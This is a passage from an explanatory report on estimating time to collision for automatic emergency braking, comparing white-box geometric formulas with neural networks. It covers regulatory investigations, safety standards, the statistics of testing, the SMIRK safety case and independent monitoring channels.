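The investigation concerned cruise control and other driver-assistance functions. NHTSA treats the fault as separate from Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB), which monitors the road whether or not those functions are on. The complaints therefore do not measure the false-alarm rate of Tesla's AEB.

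Adding radar to a camera does not necessarily prevent false braking. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA24002*, NHTSA's investigation of the CR-V and Accord, lists both a camera and a radar among the components. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints that the emergency braking system had activated without cause. Drivers alleged a crash in 31 of these and an injury in 50.

Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limitations, but many drivers said dealers could not reproduce the fault or had told them it was normal. A related NHTSA investigation, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports of needless braking and three crashes.

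These numbers do not show that Tesla's cameras are safer than Honda's combination of sensors. The Tesla cases involved a moderate loss of speed under cruise control, while the Honda cases involved emergency braking, which can slow a car much more sharply. The counts also depend on how many cars were on the road, how far people drove them and what share of affected drivers complained.

The cause of a crash can be hard to isolate even after a thorough investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) examined fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia involving Ford's partial automation. According to recorded data, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the moments before impact in either crash. The safety issues the NTSB identified include drunk driving and weaknesses in the system's driver monitoring.

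The NTSB also criticised the lack of federal requirements for recording data. To judge a TTC estimate, an investigator would need to know which object the software was tracking, what TTC it calculated in each frame and when it triggered braking. They would also need a reliable measurement of the true distance and closing speed. If a record shows only that the brakes were never applied, the system may have overestimated the TTC, missed the vehicle or failed to act on a correct estimate.

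## The case for and against white-box estimates in safety engineering

Some researchers argue that any software that can brake a vehicle should be white-box, so that engineers can check it fully and trace its faults. They also argue that engineers can predict when a formula will fail, but cannot show by testing that a network's failures are rare enough. There are serious objections to every part of this argument, and the most practical designs combine formulas with networks.

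### Who argues for white-box methods

The clearest arguments for white-box estimates come from researchers who build backup systems for automated vehicles. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that engineers must be able to analyse and verify safety-critical software fully, and that neural networks do not yet allow this. It therefore relies on a classical algorithm that finds obstacles from the geometry of LiDAR readings. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) makes the same choice for aircraft that land vertically. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based monitor for cars, partly because neural networks are hard to inspect.

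These projects all use LiDAR, so they are evidence for checkable software in general but not for single-camera TTC. *Perception Simplex* (2022) requires a collision-avoidance detector to measure an obstacle's distance within known error limits, and image growth alone cannot provide that measurement.

There is less support for white-box TTC from a single camera. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* argues that networks trained to predict TTC lack the transparency that safety-critical robots need, although its own system starts from learned depths. Darius Burschka, who co-developed the method of grouping flow by its centre, also favours single-camera geometry, but his reasons in a university news article (Schmitz, 2023) are lower cost and greater robustness than reconstructing the scene in metres, not ease of checking. These views come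 from a handful of research groups and do not show that safety engineers in general prefer white-box estimators.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, as when low sun blinds a camera. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that a system can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be dangerous because it perceives its surroundings poorly.

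Under ISO 21448, developers identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the ones they know about, and search for others until the remaining risk is acceptably small. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks. It applies to formulas as well as networks, so a geometric TTC estimate that is wrong when the camera rotates is as much a problem as a network's estimate that is wrong when the car hits a bump.

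ISO 26262 was harder to apply to networks because its software requirements assume that people write the program. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviewed each of these requirements and proposed changes and additions. In December 2024, ISO published its own guidance, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts both older standards to AI. The committee acknowledges that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, and instead asks developers to build an assurance argument for each project. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

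None of the three prescribes a white-box estimator. Priyadershi et al. (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, searched them for passages that call for explanatory evidence, and note that safety standards describe required outcomes without prescribing methods. ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as a safety-related property, but in an informative annex, which gives guidance, not requirements. The final draft from ISO also put saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, in an informative annex.

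The main text does require a safety analysis, which Priyadershi et al. link to the document's model of how causes lead to errors. A white-box estimator can provide evidence for this analysis, and so can counterfactual analysis, which involves changing an input and observing how the output responds.

Papers can easily overstate what the standards require. *A Task-Agnostic Algebraic Integrity Metric for Event-Camera Streams Toward SOTIF-Compliant Perception* (2026) claims that its formula for checking event-camera data meets the explainability requirements in section 6.3 of ISO/PAS 8800. According to the ISO document's table of contents, that section maps levels of abstraction between standards. The formula may well be easy to audit, but the paper's citation of section 6.3 is poor evidence that ISO requires an auditable formula.

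### Predicting when an estimate will be wrong

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. It has to cover when the estimator can't be trusted, and engineers can derive much of this from the formula if the estimator uses one.

Suppose a braking system can tolerate an error of 0.2 seconds in the TTC, and its software compares two frames taken 0.1 seconds apart, measuring the example car's width in the second frame to within a quarter of a pixel. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the noise formula shows that the estimate is good enough once the TTC falls to about 2.4 seconds. At 100 km/h, it is not good enough until about 1.7 seconds, the last moment when hard braking can prevent a crash. An engineer therefore knows before any test drive that this design needs a longer gap between frames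 or a sharper camera at motorway speeds.

No comparable formula exists for a network that outputs a TTC directly. Its developers can only test it on samples of driving and hope it behaves similarly in situations they haven't tested. The network of Badki and colleagues, for example, failed on a bump because its training data contained few such motions.

However, the quarter-pixel error in the calculation is an assumption. The formula converts pixel errors into errors in seconds, but only testing can show how large the pixel errors become in rain or glare. In many geometric systems, those errors come from a learned detector or flow network, so engineers still have to test every step before the formula on sampled data.

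A rule can also be easy to inspect and still be wrong. Pan and colleagues simulated a car driving towards an obstacle at the edge of its path, on straight roads and on bends. A monitor that checked a parallelogram in front of the car detected the obstacle every time, but in 36.1% of the trials it was too late to prevent a collision. On tight bends, the parallelogram left out much of the area the outer side of the car would sweep. A monitor that traced the paths of all four corners of the car prevented every collision. Both monitors use simple geometry, and an engineer could approve the parallelogram without noticing the flaw.

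Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Stress*, found a similar weakness in alarms based on distance and TTC. They simulated a small model car crossing the paths of six others, and studied 309 collisions that braking could have prevented. A set of 15 geometric alarms gave a timely warning in only 146 (47%). The alarms predicted distances by assuming every car would keep its current velocity. The other cars did, but the model car was steering and braking to avoid them. An alarm based on how hard the model car's control software had to work to stay clear gave a timely warning in 213 (69%).

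### Why testing cannot rule out rare failures

Suppose that software has the same small probability p of failing dangerously in each hour of driving. The probability that it gets through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · p ≈ 3 when p is small, so

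p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure in about 330 hours. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in 10 million hours, testers would need 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take nearly three and a half years to accumulate those hours. If a single failure occurred, the testers would need about 47 million hours in total. Strictly speaking, each new version of the software would also restart the count.

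Common failures are much easier to test for than dangerous ones, which have to be much rarer. For example, to show that a car driven for an hour a day brakes needlessly less than once a year, testers need only about 1,100 hours without a needless stop.

This is a good argument against relying on road testing alone, but it applies to formulas too, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the software works. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) found that its statistical methods largely apply to any technology, although machine learning needs extra care because a network can fit its training examples too closely.

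However, knowing how an estimator works can make testing more efficient. Suppose a certain kind of glare occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the estimator fails dangerously in at most one in 10,000 of those cases. Such glare then causes at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Testers could show this with 30,000 staged or simulated cases of glare instead of 30 million hours on the road, as long as those cases resembled real ones.

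To bound the total failure rate in this way, the engineers need a complete list of dangerous conditions. A formula gives them a good start, because each violation of its assumptions belongs on the list. A network's developers can also draw up a list, and ISO 21448 calls for one, but they have less reason to believe it is complete. This advantage of white-box estimates shrinks if the system includes a learned detector, since the engineers then need a list for the detector too.

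### Tracing a fault to its cause

In one set of simulations, Pan and colleagues' monitor failed to brake in 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead. All 75 were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle. The researchers could explain these failures. The monitor brakes when it will soon be too late for braking to work, or when the required braking is close to the car's maximum, and at very low speed neither condition was met before contact. An engineer can add a rule for this case and calculate whether it solves the problem. However, the researchers reported the fault as a result of 200,000 simulated trials, so sampling was useful even for a system made entirely of rules.

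When a network fails, its developers can often reproduce the failure but can't find its cause in the weights. Retraining the network on more examples may help, but it can also change how the network behaves in other situations, so they have to repeat the tests.

The cause may still be traceable to the training data. Borg and colleagues found that their pedestrian detector needed images of cylinders in its training data to distinguish people from simple shapes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes safety work under ISO/PAS 8800 as shifting from the implementation towards data and tools. This kind of tracing is weaker than following a calculation because it shows which change reduced the errors, but not what the network had been responding to.

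Engineers can also monitor a network without understanding it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a program that checks an AI component against formally stated rules while it runs and logs each result for later audit. A rule for TTC could come from physics. If the estimate for the example car jumped from 4 seconds to 8 in a tenth of a second, the closing speed would have to fall from 10 metres per second to about 5, far faster than brakes can slow a car. The monitor could reject that jump, but it would miss an error that grew slowly or was present from the start.

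### What lower accuracy costs

An estimator that is easy to check may be less accurate. For vehicles less than 3 seconds away in the eAP dataset, the learned estimator's average error was less than half that of the best geometric method, although their errors were much closer on EvTTC's simpler roads.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 approaches that would otherwise end in a crash, a system with a learned estimator prevents 700 and one with a formula prevents 600. The formula is safer only if the network's unforeseen failures cause more than 100 extra crashes over the same amount of driving. Developers can measure the difference in prevented crashes fairly well in tests. They can't rule out unforeseen failures, but 100 extra crashes per 1,000 dangerous approaches would be a high rate that reasonably thorough testing should reveal.

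This objection is strong when the difference in accuracy is large, but the difference between Pixel MSE and Deep Scale was small for nearby vehicles. The objection is also weaker if a failure could affect many cars at once, for example after a faulty update, because crash rates measured before the update would not include such a failure.

### A published safety case for a learned system

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues built it to show what a complete safety case for a neural network might look like, and published its code and data.

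A radar detects an object, and a formula calculates its TTC. If this is below 4 seconds, a network called YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so the system rejects it. Hand-written rules then check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is on the ground. The car brakes only if the detection passes every check.

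The TTC in this system is therefore white-box, and the safety case concerns the neural network's recognition of pedestrians. Borg and colleagues did not try to explain the network's individual decisions. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 items of evidence covering the requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. Engineers who had not helped to build the network tested it on images that were not used to train it. Borg and colleagues relied on testing because it is much more mature than formal verification for networks of this kind.

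In the hazard analysis, missing a pedestrian is more severe than braking for no reason, but the driver can still brake if the system misses someone. Braking for no reason can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The requirements therefore limit both failures, and the table shows how the system performed on the independent test images.

| Requirement | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
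|---|---|---|
| Misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Makes no more than 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |

The system needed the anomaly detector to meet the limit on false detections, but the detector caused it to miss nearly 18 times as many pedestrians as it did without it. The test images showed a woman, a child and a male road worker, three figures that were not in the training data. The road worker accounted for 92% of the additional misses.

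A detector that rejects unfamiliar images can also reject an image because the person in it looks unfamiliar. Each figure appeared in the same simulated scenarios, so about a third of the images within 50 metres should show the road worker. On that assumption, the complete system missed him in about 8% of those images, above the 7% limit it met on average.

SMIRK also drove through 25 basic scenarios with pedestrians. It hit two pedestrians, both of whom started no more than 20 metres from the car. It never braked for a simple shape in 26 runs, but if those runs were a random sample, the true rate of needless braking could be as high as 11%.

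All the tests took place in clear daylight on empty country roads, with at most one pedestrian and speeds of up to 70 km/h. The safety case shows that developers can present the evidence for a network in a form others can check. The work needed for such limited conditions suggests how large a safety case for ordinary traffic would have to be.

### Combining a network with formulas

With a geometry-structured network, developers have to assess less of the system as AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that AI parts fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and conventional parts, such as a preprocessing step, under ISO 26262. In the height-ratio system, the final division could count as conventional software, so only the network that estimates the two heights would need to be assessed as AI.

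The formula also helps engineers set requirements for the network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving an AI system's requirements from sources that include the safety requirements assigned to it and the inputs it will receive. With frames 0.1 seconds apart, keeping the error below half a second at a TTC of 4 seconds requires a height ratio accurate to about 0.003. Developers can test the network against that number, but the formula doesn't ensure that the network achieves it.

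Another option is to estimate the TTC with a network and check it with a simple geometric method. *Perception Simplex* proposes this kind of arrangement for obstacle detection, where a verifiable detector checks a more complex one for faults.

A simple check like this can catch large errors in TTC but not small ones, and it works best on the growth rate, 1/τ. The example car's growth rate is 0.25 per second, and a quarter-pixel error can shift the geometric measurement to anywhere between about 0.20 and 0.30. If an attack halved the flow in the network, the network's growth-rate estimate would fall to about 0.13, and the check would catch the error as long as the geometric method didn't use the same flow. If the network gave a TTC of 4.8 seconds instead of 4, its estimated growth rate would be 0.21, and the check would miss the error because it is within the measurement noise.

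The designers also have to decide what the car should do when the two estimates disagree. Suppose the network misses 2% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, while the geometric method misses 10% and raises a false alarm in 3%. If their errors are independent, a car that brakes when either one raises an alarm misses 0.2% of dangers but brakes needlessly in about 4% of harmless situations. A car that brakes only when both raise an alarm does so needlessly in 0.03% of harmless situations, but it misses 11.8% of dangers. SMIRK requires agreement, which is why adding the anomaly detector reduced its false detections and increased its misses.

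### A separate channel that can brake

A more thorough solution is to give the checking system its own sensor and direct control of the brakes. Pan and colleagues designed their monitor this way for an experimental vehicle at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The monitor has its own low-mounted LiDAR and small computer. The main driving software sends it the planned path, and it checks the strip of road the car's body will pass through.

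The monitor brakes if an object is already in the strip within stopping distance, even if it has not yet measured the object's speed. Once it has measured the speed, it can also brake if it predicts a collision and there is almost no time left to prevent it. In most cases it waits for the same result in two or three successive scans to avoid reacting to noise.

The researchers tested these rules at 3 to 30 km/h in simulations that supplied noisy object positions and speeds, not raw LiDAR data. The monitor braked in 99.95% of avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead, but in 75.8% of those with something crossing the road. It braked needlessly in 1.12% of harmless crossings. In crossings, the monitor gave its brake command an average of 0.05 seconds before it would have been too late.

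This is partly because the rule for objects already in the strip stops applying after three scans, once the monitor is tracking an object's speed. The remaining rules do not treat a narrow target such as a pedestrian as urgent until the gap is very small. The researchers accept these misses to keep false alarms low, because they expect the main software to handle any crossing it can detect in time. The monitor is meant for sudden hazards close to the car, so it could not replace a camera that has to detect a stationary vehicle 50 metres ahead.

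### When two channels fail together

If two channels each miss one danger in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both should miss the same danger about once in a million. But if 5% of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as glare in a camera that both use, both miss about one danger in 20,000, which is 50 times as many. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and at these rates it produces far more joint misses than coincidence does. Improving either channel without reducing its misses from glare would hardly change how often both miss.

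A learned TTC estimate and a geometric one from the same camera can fail for many of the same reasons. For example, dirt on the lens affects both. If they also rely on the same detector, neither method will produce an estimate for a vehicle the detector misses, however different their calculations are.

A second sensor removes some of these shared causes. LiDAR, for example, supplies its own light, so it does not need daylight. But estimates from two sensors can still rely on the same assumption. If the camera and LiDAR estimates both assume constant velocity, they will both overestimate the time to collision when a car ahead starts to brake. Pan and colleagues' monitor has its own sensor but gets the car's planned path from the main software, so it checks the wrong strip of road if the car leaves that path.

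*Dual Stress* shows how much such dependence can matter. The 15 geometric alarms failed to give a timely warning in 163 of the 309 preventable collisions, and the alarm based on the control software failed in 96. Both failed in 78 collisions, compared with about 51 expected if their failures had been independent. Chahine and colleagues found that these 78 conflicts had developed too quickly for either to warn in time.

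Both kinds of alarm also used the same measurements of the cars' positions and speeds. When the researchers delayed those measurements by a tenth of a second, added noise and dropped some of them, the number of preventable collisions rose from 309 to 1,066. The share that only the control-software alarm caught in time fell from 27.5% to 17%.
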